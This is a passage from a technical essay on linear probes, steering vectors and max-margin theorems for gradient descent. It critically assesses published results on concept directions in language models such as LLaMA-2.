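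The theorem does not specify how much weight, so suppose, as an example, that each activation is ±s along the encoding direction plus its own noise vector of length R, with all the noise vectors at right angles to one another and to the encoding direction. Minimising the length of w for a fixed margin makes its component along the encoding direction √n·s/R times as large as its noise component, where n is the number of activations. If s is a tenth of R, the max-margin direction is about 30 degrees from the encoding direction with 300 activations and 10 degrees with 3,000. The difference-in-means direction is the same in this case. More data therefore reduces error from random noise, but it can't remove error from a lasting correlation.

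### What happens when someone removes the probe's direction

Kumar and colleagues tested removal rather than steering. They used *iterative null-space projection*, which trains a linear probe for a concept, removes the component of every activation along the probe's readout direction, and repeats. If a network performs worse on its task afterwards, some researchers take this as evidence that the network was using the concept.

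With the four statements, removing the component along (1, 1) changes the second coordinate from h₂ to (h₂ − h₁)/2. A classifier that used only tense now also depends on truth, so the procedure has created the dependence it was supposed to remove. The removal also moves the statements at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, so their tenses can no longer be distinguished.

Kumar and colleagues looked for such damage in classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so removing it should have had no effect. In one task, the classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. In another, it classified the sentiment of tweets, and the concept was the author's race. They varied how strongly the task and concept were correlated in the data used to remove the concept.

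On the contradiction task, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero, but not at zero. This is good evidence that the probes were removing features of the task, because repeated projection alone did not have the same effect. On a synthetic task of detecting number words, with sentence length as the concept, accuracy fell to chance even without correlation, which may be partly due to removing so many directions.

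Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic task, when the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of cases, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when its accuracy began to fall, which was more than before the removal. A fall in accuracy after removing a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the original network used the concept.

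### Premises that would make the inference valid

There is a valid argument from representation to steering, but it starts from how the concept is encoded and not from a probe's score. Take pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ only in the concept, with activations h and h′, and suppose that:

1. The difference h′ − h is the same vector δ for every pair.
2. The network's output on x′ differs from its output on x in the intended way.
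3. The change in the input affects the output only through this activation.

Adding δ to h then produces exactly h′, so the network must give the same output as it does on x′. The proof does not assume that the downstream map is linear, and it does not use a probe. A readout direction such as (1, −1) in the earlier example would not work in place of δ. The network with z = h₂ satisfies the first and third premises but not the second, because its output is the same for true and false statements.

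An experimenter can test all three premises on a sample of pairs. Running the network on both inputs tests the second. To test the third, the experimenter can copy h′ into the run on x and check whether the output becomes the one for x′, much as Marks and Tegmark did with Toronto and Chicago. This premise may fail in a transformer because later layers also use the activations at other positions.

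The first premise will never hold exactly, but the experimenter can measure how far each pair's difference is from the average difference. If the behaviour measure changes by at most L per unit of distance between activations, then its value after steering with δ differs from its value on x′ by at most L times the distance between h + δ and h′. The experimenter can estimate L from examples, but a few examples cannot guarantee an upper limit for a deep network.

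Without matched pairs, we have to estimate δ from the class means or the covariance formula, which means also assuming that the concept is uncorrelated with other features. We can check this assumption only for features that someone has labelled. Matched pairs do not avoid the problem entirely, since changing "Canada" to "the United States" also changes which country the sentence mentions.

A probe's readout direction is the right one to add in one special case. Suppose the output is an exact linear function of the activation, z = a·h, and the activations vary in every direction. A least-squares probe trained to predict the output, not the concept's label, then recovers the vector a exactly, and adding a to h raises z by the squared length of a. If the activations do not vary in some direction, the data do not determine the probe's weight in that direction, as with the constant coordinate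 in the counterexample.

For a nonlinear downstream map, an experimenter can check the proposed vector against the gradient at each activation, or measure the vector's capacity and alignment. Shafran and Geva extend these measures to later output positions by adding up the effects on each position. Either check is itself a test of steerability for short vectors. The probe may have suggested which vector to try, but the rest of the argument doesn't use its accuracy.

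## What margin theorems about gradient descent prove

The counterexamples so far are hand-made networks, and training might never produce such cases. Networks usually learn by *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Several theorems describe where this process leads when the network can classify its training data perfectly. Their conclusions involve margins, but they don't prove that training moves the two classes of a concept apart.

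### One linear classifier on fixed data

Soudry and colleagues analysed a single linear classifier. Each training example is a fixed vector xₙ with a label yₙ of +1 or −1. If the classifier is a probe, xₙ is an activation. Gradient descent adjusts the weights w to reduce the sum of the losses ℓ(yₙ w·xₙ). The theorem has three assumptions:

- Some hyperplane through the origin separates the examples.
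- The loss is smooth and falls towards zero as the score grows, and for large scores u its slope shrinks like e⁻ᵘ. The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and the exponential loss e⁻ᵘ both qualify.
- The step size is constant and below a limit that depends on the loss and the data.

From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which yₙ ŵ·xₙ is at least 1 on every example. Minimising the length under this condition amounts to maximising the smallest score at a fixed length, so ŵ points in the max-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore tends to the max-margin direction, with an error of order 1/log t for almost all datasets. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

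The proof first shows that the weights can't converge to a finite value. Let w* be a separating vector. The inner product of w* with the gradient of the loss is a sum of terms ℓ′(yₙ w·xₙ) × yₙ w*·xₙ. Each term is negative, because the loss is decreasing and w* classifies every example correctly, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But small steps on a smooth loss drive the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if yₙ w·xₙ grows without limit for every example.

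As the scores grow, the examples nearest to the hyperplane dominate the gradient. An example with score u has a coefficient of about e⁻ᵘ in the gradient. If w has length 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the hyperplane, their scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer one's coefficient is about 22,000 times as large. In the limit, w is a sum of the nearest examples, each multiplied by its label and by a nonnegative number. A vector of this form that separates the data satisfies the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem. Because that problem is convex, any vector that satisfies the conditions solves it.

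The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If the scores of the nearest examples grow like log t, each of these examples contributes a term of size about 1/t to the gradient, and the increase in log t per step is also about 1/t.

Two points are enough to see the speed. Put a true statement at (1, 0) and a false one at (0, −2), use the exponential loss, start at w = (0, 0) and take very small steps, so that t (now the step size times the number of steps) is practically continuous. The two weights then evolve independently, with the exact solution

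w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

The max-margin direction is (2, 1), so w₂/w₁ should approach ½. The formulas give about ½ + 0.69/log t.

| Time t | Training loss | Weights | Angle from the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 2 | along (1, 2) | 36.9° |
| 10 | 0.115 | (2.40, 1.86) | 11.2° |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | (6.91, 4.15) | 4.4° |
| 1 million | 0.00000125 | (13.8, 7.6) | 2.3° |
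| 1 trillion | about 10⁻¹² | (27.6, 14.5) | 1.1° |

The classifier gets both statements right from the first step. After that, halving the angle eventually requires squaring the training time. The first step points along (1, 2), which is the difference-in-means direction. The first step always points in that direction when the two classes have equal numbers of examples and the weights start at zero, because every example then has equal weight in the gradient. A probe stopped early may therefore have a readout direction closer to the difference in means than one trained for longer.

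### Which separator, and on which data

This theorem assumes that the data are linearly separable, so it can't be evidence that they are. If 300 activations in 4,096 dimensions are labeled by coin toss, gradient descent will find the max-margin direction for those labels. The theorem proves only which of the many separating directions gradient descent approaches. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a probe, this direction typically puts some weight on unrelated features.

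Which separator training finds depends on the details of training. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction for losses whose slope shrinks faster than any power of the score, under added assumptions about convergence. With a loss that shrinks like a power of the score, gradient descent does not converge to that direction. With the hinge loss, it typically stops at a finite point that depends on where it started. A fixed penalty on the length of the weights, common in logistic regression, also generally leads to a different direction. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can do the same. Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million passes over a small dataset, and it separated the classes without approaching the max-margin direction. Developers usually train large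 language models with variants of Adam.

Shamir's bound on new data needs the whole distribution to be separable with margin γ, for vectors of length at most 1. A classifier trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) for time T on m independent examples then has, with high probability, an error rate on new examples of at most the order of

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m),

up to logarithmic factors. Decodability already follows from that assumption. The bound adds that training on a limited sample finds a good probe, and does so long before the weights are close to the max-margin direction. If γ is 0.05, an error of order 1/log T guarantees a positive margin on every example only once T exceeds something like e²⁰, or 485 million. The term 1/(γ²T) is down to 0.01 at T = 40,000.

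If the training sample is separable but the full distribution is not, long training can increase the loss on new examples. The weights keep growing, so any new example on the wrong side of the max-margin hyperplane gets an increasingly confident wrong score. Soudry and colleagues show that the validation loss then grows logarithmically with the number of training steps. They saw a similar pattern in a convolutional image classifier. Between passes 50 and 4,000 over the training data, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A probe trained on separable activations can likewise have respectable accuracy but a worse log loss than a constant guess. Whether it counts as evidence of decodability then depends on whether the experimenter reports accuracy or log loss.

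### The margin of a whole network

These theorems cover classifiers whose inputs stay fixed during training. In a deep network, training changes the activations as well as the weights applied to them. Soudry and colleagues' result therefore applies directly to the last layer only if its input activations stop changing and are separable by then.

A more general theory covers *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all parameters θ by a positive number c multiplies the output Φ(θ; x) by cᴸ for some fixed L. A network of linear layers and ReLUs (units that output max(0, z) for an input z) has this property if it has no constant terms, and L is then its number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, define its normalised margin as

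the smallest value of yₙ Φ(θ; xₙ) in the training set, divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all parameters in all layers. Without the division, the network could increase its margin just by scaling up its weights.

They start the analysis when the total training loss is below ℓ(0), the loss of an example with score zero. Every example must then have a positive score, so they assume perfect training accuracy. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the normalised margin itself shrinks to zero. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the parameters also converge in direction.

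The limit satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every yₙ Φ(θ; xₙ) at 1 or more. This means that θ is a sum of the gradients of the outputs on the examples where yₙ Φ(θ; xₙ) is exactly 1, with each gradient multiplied by its example's label and a nonnegative number. These conditions guarantee the largest margin in the linear case, but not for a deep network, where the problem is not convex.

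*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and a network with two hidden ReLUs. Under the usual random initialisations, there is a positive probability that one unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the other starts active on neither. The inactive unit then has no gradient and never changes, so the network can only use the active one to fit both inputs. It converges in direction to a solution whose squared weights add up to 8 when scaled to output 1 on both inputs, which is a normalised margin of 0.125. Using a separate unit for each input would need a total of only about 3.9, for a margin of 0.26. The solution that training reaches is not even a local optimum of the margin problem, because using the inactive unit slightly would already reduce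 the total. With inputs that point in more nearly opposite directions, the best margin can exceed the one reached by an arbitrarily large factor.

Fully connected networks without nonlinearities reach the global optimum. But the theory does not cover language models, because it requires homogeneity, which rules out constant terms and skip connections, and a transformer's residual stream is a skip connection. Ji and Telgarsky observed that margins also seemed to converge during the training of DenseNet, an image classifier with constant terms and skip connections, and left explaining this as an open problem.

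Even a network with the largest possible normalised margin need not have a margin between its classes in a given hidden layer. Take the four inputs (±1, ±1), labelled +1 if the signs differ and −1 if they agree. This is XOR again, so no hyperplane separates the inputs. The network

z = |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|

needs only four ReLUs, because |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), and it outputs 2 or −2 with the correct sign every time. Its normalised margin is positive. If an early layer just passes on the positive and negative parts of x₁ and x₂, the classes remain inseparable there, and a later layer does the separating.

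The network's output is linear in the last weight vector, so the KKT conditions for that vector are exactly the optimality conditions for a linear max-margin classifier on the last hidden layer's activations. In the limiting network, the last weight vector therefore points in the max-margin direction for those activations. This is again a result about the choice of separator, and it doesn't show that training placed the activations of the two classes as far apart as it could have. The guarantee doesn't extend to earlier layers. Vardi and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network whose first-layer weights don't have the smallest norm, even locally, among those that achieve the required outputs with the last layer held fixed.

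### Where separability is a conclusion

If a network ends in a linear layer, z = w·h + b, and classifies every training example correctly, then its training activations h are linearly separable. Correct classification means that y(w·h + b) > 0 for every training activation h with label y = ±1, so the hyperplane w·h + b = 0 separates the two classes. This holds however the weights were found, so the proof needs no theory of gradient descent.

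With more than two classes, the network chooses the class with the highest logit, and the difference between the weight vectors of classes i and j separates those two classes. But there may be no hyperplane that separates one class from all the rest. If three classes have activations h = −1, 0 and 1, and their logits are −h, ½ and h, the network classifies all three correctly, but no threshold on h separates the middle class from the other two together.

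The argument applies to the label the network was trained to predict, at the last layer and on the training set. It proves little about structure in the data, because large networks can fit even random labels, and their last-layer activations are then linearly separable by those labels. If the network is also accurate on new inputs, its final linear layer is an accurate probe, so the label is linearly decodable.

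Steerability at this layer also follows for a two-class network with a linear output, because adding w to h raises z more than adding any other vector of the same length. This is the simplest case in which all three claims hold, and they all hold for the same vector, w.

A separately trained probe may still have a different weight vector from the network's. In the earlier example of 300 activations, suppose the network's vector is w + 3u and the probe's is w − 3u. These point in nearly opposite directions, so adding the probe's direction would lower the output instead of raising it. The implicit bias of gradient descent can make the two directions agree. In the limit, the last-layer weight vector of a homogeneous network points in the max-margin direction for its activations. An unpenalised probe without an intercept, trained by gradient descent on the same activations and labels, approaches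 the same direction. Under these conditions, adding the probe's direction at the last layer steers the network's output for the trained label.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a stronger pattern, *neural collapse*, in image classifiers that they kept training well after the training error reached zero. At the last hidden layer, the activations of each class converge towards their mean. The class means, measured from their overall average, line up with the classifier's weight vectors.

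Theorists usually derive it in a simplified model that leaves out the upstream map and lets training choose every activation freely. For two classes, the model minimises

Σ ℓ(yₙ w·hₙ) + λ(‖w‖² + Σ ‖hₙ‖²)

over w and all the hₙ, where λ > 0 sets the strength of a penalty on length. Hold w fixed and consider one example. Any part of hₙ at right angles to w costs something and does not change the score, so the best hₙ is a multiple of yₙw. With a convex loss, the best multiple is unique and the same for every example. All positive activations therefore sit at one point cw, and all negative ones at −cw. Unless the penalty is so strong that everything shrinks to zero, the classes are separable, and the difference-in-means direction coincides with the network's readout direction. Adding the difference in means at this layer then steers the output as effectively as adding w. With more than two classes,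 the corresponding result needs classes of equal size and enough dimensions.

The model has no inputs, so it can't predict what happens on new ones. Its activations would collapse in the same way if the labels were assigned at random. How closely a real network matches the model depends on how long training continues and whether the earlier layers are flexible enough to place every training activation where it best suits the last layer.

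### Concepts that were never training labels

No one trains a language model to output a truth label after every sentence. The argument from zero training error therefore applies to truth only where the correct output reveals it, such as just before the answer to a TRUE-or-FALSE question. It does not apply at the full stop of a plain statement, or in any middle layer.

A network's output can depend on a concept that is not linearly decodable from its last hidden layer. In the XOR network, the output depends on x₁ for every input. If we add another hidden layer that holds only the positive and negative parts of z, its activations are the same for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the same for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Inputs with x₁ = 1 and inputs with x₁ = −1 then have the same mean activation, so x₁ is not linearly decodable under any convex loss, although the trained label is linearly separable.

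Under complete neural collapse, a classifier for truth would have only two possible activations in its last hidden layer, so the tense of a sentence could be read from that layer only to the extent that tense correlates with truth. Deep networks without nonlinearities behave similarly. Vardi and colleagues show that, in the limit, each weight matrix of such a network, divided by its norm, has rank one. The activations in each hidden layer then lie along a single line, with each input's position given by its score in the max-margin direction. Training on one label can thus make other labels harder to decode linearly.

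A proof that a language model represents truth or language linearly needs a further premise that connects the concept to the tokens the model learns to predict. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, assume that hidden concepts generate the text.

### When a context has several continuations

Next-token prediction is a classification task with the vocabulary as its classes, but the same input can have different labels. Suppose a training text contains one context four times, followed by "mat" three times and "sofa" once. The model computes the same embedding h each time, so no weights can rank "mat" first in three cases and "sofa" first in the fourth. The data are therefore not separable in the usual sense, and the loss cannot approach zero. The lowest average loss on this context is the entropy of its continuations, about 0.56 nats, which the model reaches when it gives "mat" a probability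 of ¾ and "sofa" ¼.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, treats each distinct context as one example whose label is the whole distribution of its next tokens. Most tokens in the vocabulary never follow a given context. To approach the entropy bound, the model has to do two things:

- Among the tokens that do follow the context, logits must differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. In the example, the logit of "mat" must exceed that of "sofa" by log 3, or about 1.1.
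- Every token that follows the context must gain an ever larger lead over every token that never does.

A model can approach the correct next-token probabilities for all contexts at once if some weights produce the correct finite logit differences between the tokens that occur after each context, and some change to the weights increases those tokens' leads over all other tokens without disturbing the differences. Thrampoulidis calls conditions of this kind *NTP-separability conditions*, and they replace ordinary separability. For a linear model with fixed context embeddings, gradient descent then sets the finite differences correctly, while the rest of the weights grow without limit in the direction that maximises a margin between tokens that occur after a context and tokens that do not.

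This notion compares tokens within one context, whereas linear separability of a concept compares contexts. The two are connected in the special case where the token "the" follows every training context at least once. For any other token *a*, the logit of *a* minus the logit of "the" then approaches a fixed number in contexts that *a* follows and falls without limit in all the others. Late enough in training, one threshold therefore separates the two groups of contexts, and the weight vector of *a* minus that of "the" is normal to the separating hyperplane. The separable property is "*a* has followed this context", which is a fact about the training text and may have little to do with truth.

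In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) train the embeddings freely, as in the model of neural collapse, instead of fixing them. They study the optimal solution as a penalty on length shrinks to zero, rather than the path of gradient descent. The logits split into a finite part, which encodes how often each token follows each context, and a growing part, which depends only on which tokens ever follow that context. In the limit, two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens have embeddings that point in the same direction, no matter how much the frequencies of those tokens differ.

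They compared this prediction with a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories. The dataset had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. At the end of training, the loss was within about 10⁻⁴ of the entropy bound, and the pattern of similarities between the model's embeddings closely resembled the predicted one.

The analysis predicts that if true and false statements can be followed by the same tokens, the growing part of the logits can't distinguish them, and only the finite part, which encodes frequencies, could. But the analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, and large models have far fewer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions and about 128,000 tokens. Most long contexts in a large corpus also occur only once, so they have a single recorded continuation and the ordinary notion of separability applies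 again.

### The theorems and the three claims

"Last layer" in the table means the last hidden layer, whose activations the output weights read.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soudry and colleagues | Fixed inputs, separable sample, loss with an exponential tail, small steps | The weights tend to the max-margin direction | None of the three; separability is assumed |
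| Shamir | Distribution separable with margin γ, independent examples | Low error on new data | Decodability, by a probe that training finds |
| Lyu and Li; Ji and Telgarsky | Homogeneous network, perfect training accuracy, gradient flow | The parameters converge in direction to a KKT point | No new claim; perfect accuracy already gives last-layer separability |
| Zero training error | Linear output layer, two classes, perfect training accuracy | The output weights separate the training activations | Separability and steerability of the trained label at the last layer |
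| Neural collapse, two classes | Freely chosen activations, penalties on length | Each class shrinks to a point in line with the output weights | The same two claims, now also for the difference-in-means direction |
| Thrampoulidis | Fixed context embeddings, linear model, NTP-separability | Logits match token frequencies, and a next-token margin grows to its maximum | None for a general concept |
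| Zhao and colleagues | Freely chosen embeddings, at least as many dimensions as tokens, vanishing penalty | Contexts with the same possible next tokens share a direction | Separability by possible next token, if another token follows every context |

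## What is proved about concept directions in language models

Two papers start from different premises about how concepts relate to tokens. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, assume that hidden concepts generate the text. Park and colleagues define a concept through pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", that differ only in that concept. Both papers study the last step of a language model, where the probability of token y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

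### Concepts that generate the next token

The model of Jiang and colleagues has m binary concepts, and each combination of their values corresponds to one token, so three concepts give eight tokens. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to royalty but leaves the gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow. The probability of the next token depends only on the concepts that the context settles.

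Two lookup tables replace the network, one with a freely trainable embedding for each kind of context and the other with a freely trainable unembedding for each token. The results therefore don't depend on any particular architecture, but they leave out any constraints the earlier layers impose.

For a pair of tokens that differ only in one concept, let Δ be the unembedding of the token with concept value 1 minus that of the token with value 0. Jiang and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded if all its differences Δ are positive multiples of one vector. This is the subspace reading of Park and colleagues, and it does not imply linear separability. Suppose that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" have the one-dimensional unembeddings 0, 1, 5 and 6. Both female-minus-male differences equal 1, but no threshold separates the male words from the female ones. The male and female means differ,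 so a linear probe on these four unembeddings would still beat a constant guess under log loss.

### Matching odds give parallel differences in a subspace

The first main theorem concerns contexts that leave the concept open. It assumes that in every such context, and for every pair of tokens, the learned odds between the two tokens equal the overall odds of the concept. The formula for next-token probabilities gives

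log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)·Δ.

Under the assumption, the right-hand side is the same for every pair. A vector's inner products with a set of vectors determine its projection onto their span, so all the differences Δ for the concept have the same projection onto the span of these contexts' embeddings.

The theorem does not constrain the differences outside that span. Contexts that determine the concept's value matter most for predicting it, and they may lie outside the span. The theorem also gives no direction for a concept whose two values are equally common, because the log-odds are then zero and the shared component is the zero vector.

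Jiang and colleagues argue that the assumption holds when the concepts are independent. But independence determines the odds only for tokens that the context allows. If the context makes it certain that the next word refers to royalty, "man" and "woman" both have a true probability of zero, and the training data do not determine the odds between them. The theorem requires the learned odds to be correct in such contexts too.

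According to an appendix, if a concept depends directly on k others, the relevant components of its differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. When k is three, the subspace can have eight dimensions, so even perfectly matched odds do not guarantee a single direction.

### Why gradient descent can make the differences parallel

The next theorem deals with contexts that do settle the concept. Take one context that settles only that the next word is female, and another that settles only that it is male. Keep their embeddings λ₁ and λ₀ fixed and train the unembeddings. For each pair of tokens, Jiang and colleagues use the loss

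exp(−Δ·λ₁) + exp(Δ·λ₀).

This is the exponential loss of a linear classifier through the origin, with weight vector Δ, one positive example λ₁ and one negative example λ₀. The two examples are the same for every pair of tokens. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the direction of each Δ converges to the max-margin direction for those examples, so all the differences become parallel whatever their initial values.

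For instance, let λ₁ = (1, 0) and λ₀ = (0, −1), and write Δ = (a, b). The loss is e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ, so the two coordinates evolve independently. With very small steps,

a(t) = log(exp(a(0)) + t), and likewise for b.

Suppose the difference between king and queen starts at (2, −1) and the difference between man and woman starts at (−1, 2), so their cosine is −0.8. At t = 10 they are about (2.86, 2.34) and (2.34, 2.86), and their cosine is 0.98. Both approach the direction (1, 1).

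The theorem requires only that the two embeddings differ, but that condition is not enough. Let λ₁ = (1, 0) and λ₀ = (2, 0). A classifier through the origin with weights (a, b) would need a > 0 for the first example and 2a < 0 for the second, which is impossible. The loss e⁻ᵃ + e²ᵃ has its minimum at a ≈ −0.23 and does not depend on b, so training never changes b. Differences (a, b) that start at (0, 1) and (0, −1) therefore end at about (−0.23, 1) and (−0.23, −1), with a cosine of −0.90 instead of 1.

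The proof in the paper's appendix uses a result from Soudry and colleagues that requires separable data, but it does not show that the two examples are separable. The conclusion holds if neither embedding is a positive multiple of the other. Random high-dimensional vectors almost always meet this condition, so the error affects the theorem's statement more than its usefulness.

A more serious limitation is that the loss includes only two kinds of context and depends only on the odds within pairs. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which an incomplete set of contexts produces differences that are not all parallel. When the model learns only the conditional probabilities for the first two of three concepts, the direction for the second concept can depend on the value of the first. Removing this dependence requires more kinds of context.

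### Training the embeddings too

If the embeddings are also trained, gradient descent can align them with the unembeddings. The simplest case has two vectors u and v and the loss L = exp(−u·v). A step of size η adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. This multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. The sum grows without limit while the difference stays bounded, so u and v end up pointing in the same direction.

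Jiang and colleagues extend this argument to the two contexts and all pairs of tokens for one concept. They assume that the differences Δ and the embeddings λ₁ and λ₀ all start at right angles to one another and equal in length. All the differences then become parallel to λ₁ − λ₀. The direction used to read the concept from a context would therefore also be the direction in which the context's embedding moves when the concept changes.

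With m concepts, each concept has 2ᵐ⁻¹ pairs of tokens, so exact orthogonality requires 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 2 perpendicular vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, it can hold for at most 12 concepts. Jiang and colleagues point out that random vectors in many dimensions satisfy the condition approximately, and their simulations suggest that the condition is unnecessary.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

The simulations use the ordinary cross-entropy loss on data from randomly generated concept models. The number of dimensions equals the number of concepts, which is too small for the orthogonal initialization that the theorem assumes. The table gives average cosines, first between differences of the same kind for one concept, then between differences of the two kinds.

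| Training setting | Token differences | Context differences | Token with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 concepts, stochastic gradient descent | 0.972–0.997 | 0.971–0.985 | 0.973–0.990 |
| 3–7 concepts, Adam | 0.910–0.996 | 0.918–0.977 | 0.926–0.983 |
| 10 concepts, at most 100 patterns of settled and open concepts | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| 10 concepts, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
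| 12 concepts, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The first two rows are good evidence that parallel differences arise well beyond the narrow conditions of the theorems. The last two rows are closer to real language, where most combinations of concepts have no word of their own. In those rows, the token differences stay fairly parallel, but the context differences align much less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that insufficient training or the additional zero probabilities may explain this.

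The alignment in LLaMA-2-7B was much weaker. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of ambiguous sentences from the Winograd Schema, in which changing one or two words changes the meaning. They compared the difference between the two contexts with the difference between the words that distinguish them. Matching pairs had an average cosine of 0.042 and a maximum of 0.161, compared with 0.011 and 0.081 for mismatched pairs. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012.

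In a second test, Jiang and colleagues used translated sentences. The average difference between French and Spanish contexts was most similar to the token differences for French–Spanish and related language pairs. Both tests show an association in the predicted direction. But they overstate the evidence when they say the partial alignment strongly validates their theory, because a cosine of 0.042 is far from the limit of 1 that the theorem predicts.

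### What follows for steering at the last layer

Jiang and colleagues call the differences "steering vectors", but they add none of them to an activation. A steering result does follow from parallel differences, however. If we replace λ(x) with λ(x) + αv, the log-odds of the two tokens in a pair change by exactly

αv·Δ.

Suppose that, for every token pair that expresses a concept, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector u. Because the logits are linear in the final vector, adding any positive multiple of u to that vector raises the odds of the intended token in every pair and every context. Adding random vectors of the same length does not change the log-odds on average. So u is steerable at the last layer if behaviour is measured by the log-odds within these pairs.

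Parallel differences are sufficient for this but not necessary. Any vector v that has a positive inner product with every Δ would work, and such a vector can exist even if the differences point in many directions.

Odds within a pair also measure only how likely one word is relative to the other. The same vector changes the logits of all other tokens, so the odds of "queen" over "king" can rise while "queen" becomes less likely overall, just as "green" became less likely when "blue" gained faster.

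Adding αv to the final vector changes the logit of each token y by αv·γ(y) in every context, which amounts to giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty. Later positions don't use this vector, so the intervention can affect the rest of the text only by changing which token comes next. It would work the same way even if the earlier layers had never computed the concept.

### One direction for reading and another for steering

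Park and colleagues assign each concept two directions. The *unembedding direction* γ_W of a concept W is the direction its token differences share, if they share one. Their first theorem is about measurement. Given that the next token is one of the two words in a pair, the log-odds of the second word over the first are a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ_W. This follows directly from the formula for the log-odds.

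The unembedding direction thus measures how likely the model is to output one word rather than another. It also predicts a concept's label if the word the model is more likely to output usually matches that label. Park and colleagues tested the direction for French versus Spanish on random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. Scores along this direction distinguished the languages, as predicted, while scores along the direction for male versus female did not. They note that a trained probe could also have picked up a correlation, for example if the French texts were disproportionately about men, whereas the unembedding direction doesn't depend on the texts collected.

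The *embedding direction* λ_W describes how a context's embedding changes when the concept W changes. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," ideally differ in how likely the next word is to be female, but not in how likely it is to be French. If the embeddings in every such pair differ by a positive multiple of the same vector, that vector is λ_W. In the terms used for probes, γ_W is a readout direction and λ_W is an encoding direction.

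The second theorem covers intervention. Adding λ_W raises the odds of the intended word in every pair for W and leaves the odds unchanged in pairs for any *causally separable* concept Z. Two concepts are causally separable if words exist for all four combinations of their values, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" do for gender and language. Much of this is already in the definition of λ_W, which considers only changes of context that do not affect Z. The theorem adds that the same vector works from any starting context and at any strength, because the last step is linear.

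A two-dimensional example shows why the directions can differ. Let γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (1, 1). Adding γ_W to an embedding raises the scores for both W and Z by 1. Adding λ_W = (1, −1) also raises the score for W by 1 but leaves the score for Z unchanged, as the stricter intervention reading requires.

### The causal inner product

Whether two unembedding directions are perpendicular depends on coordinates that the model's predictions do not determine. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every embedding by 10. Every product λ(x)·γ(y) stays the same, and so does every probability. But the perpendicular unembedding directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Parallel differences remain parallel, and steering effects stay the same if we transform the steering vector in the same way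 as the embeddings.

Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product that fits the concepts. They replace γ·γ′ with γ·Mγ′, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, and require that causally separable concepts be at right angles. Any such *causal inner product* converts one kind of direction into the other, because λ_W = Mγ_W. In the example,

M = [1, −1; −1, 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. It gives M(1, 0) = (1, −1), which is the embedding direction found above.

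The conversion is useful because pairs of words are much easier to find than pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept. Its proof assumes that each concept belongs to a full set of concepts whose directions form a basis, and that all the others in the set are causally separable from it. For LLaMA-2-7B, each concept would need 4,095 others, whereas Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in total.

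To estimate M, they also assume that, for tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, scores along λ_W and λ_Z are uncorrelated. This leaves one free scale factor per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these factors and set them all to 1, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. Haufe and colleagues also used a covariance matrix to turn a readout direction into an encoding direction, but they used the covariance of the activations.

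For 26 of the 27 concepts, the token differences aligned more closely with the concept's direction than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Park and colleagues computed each direction without the pair they were testing, so a pair's contribution to the average does not explain the result.

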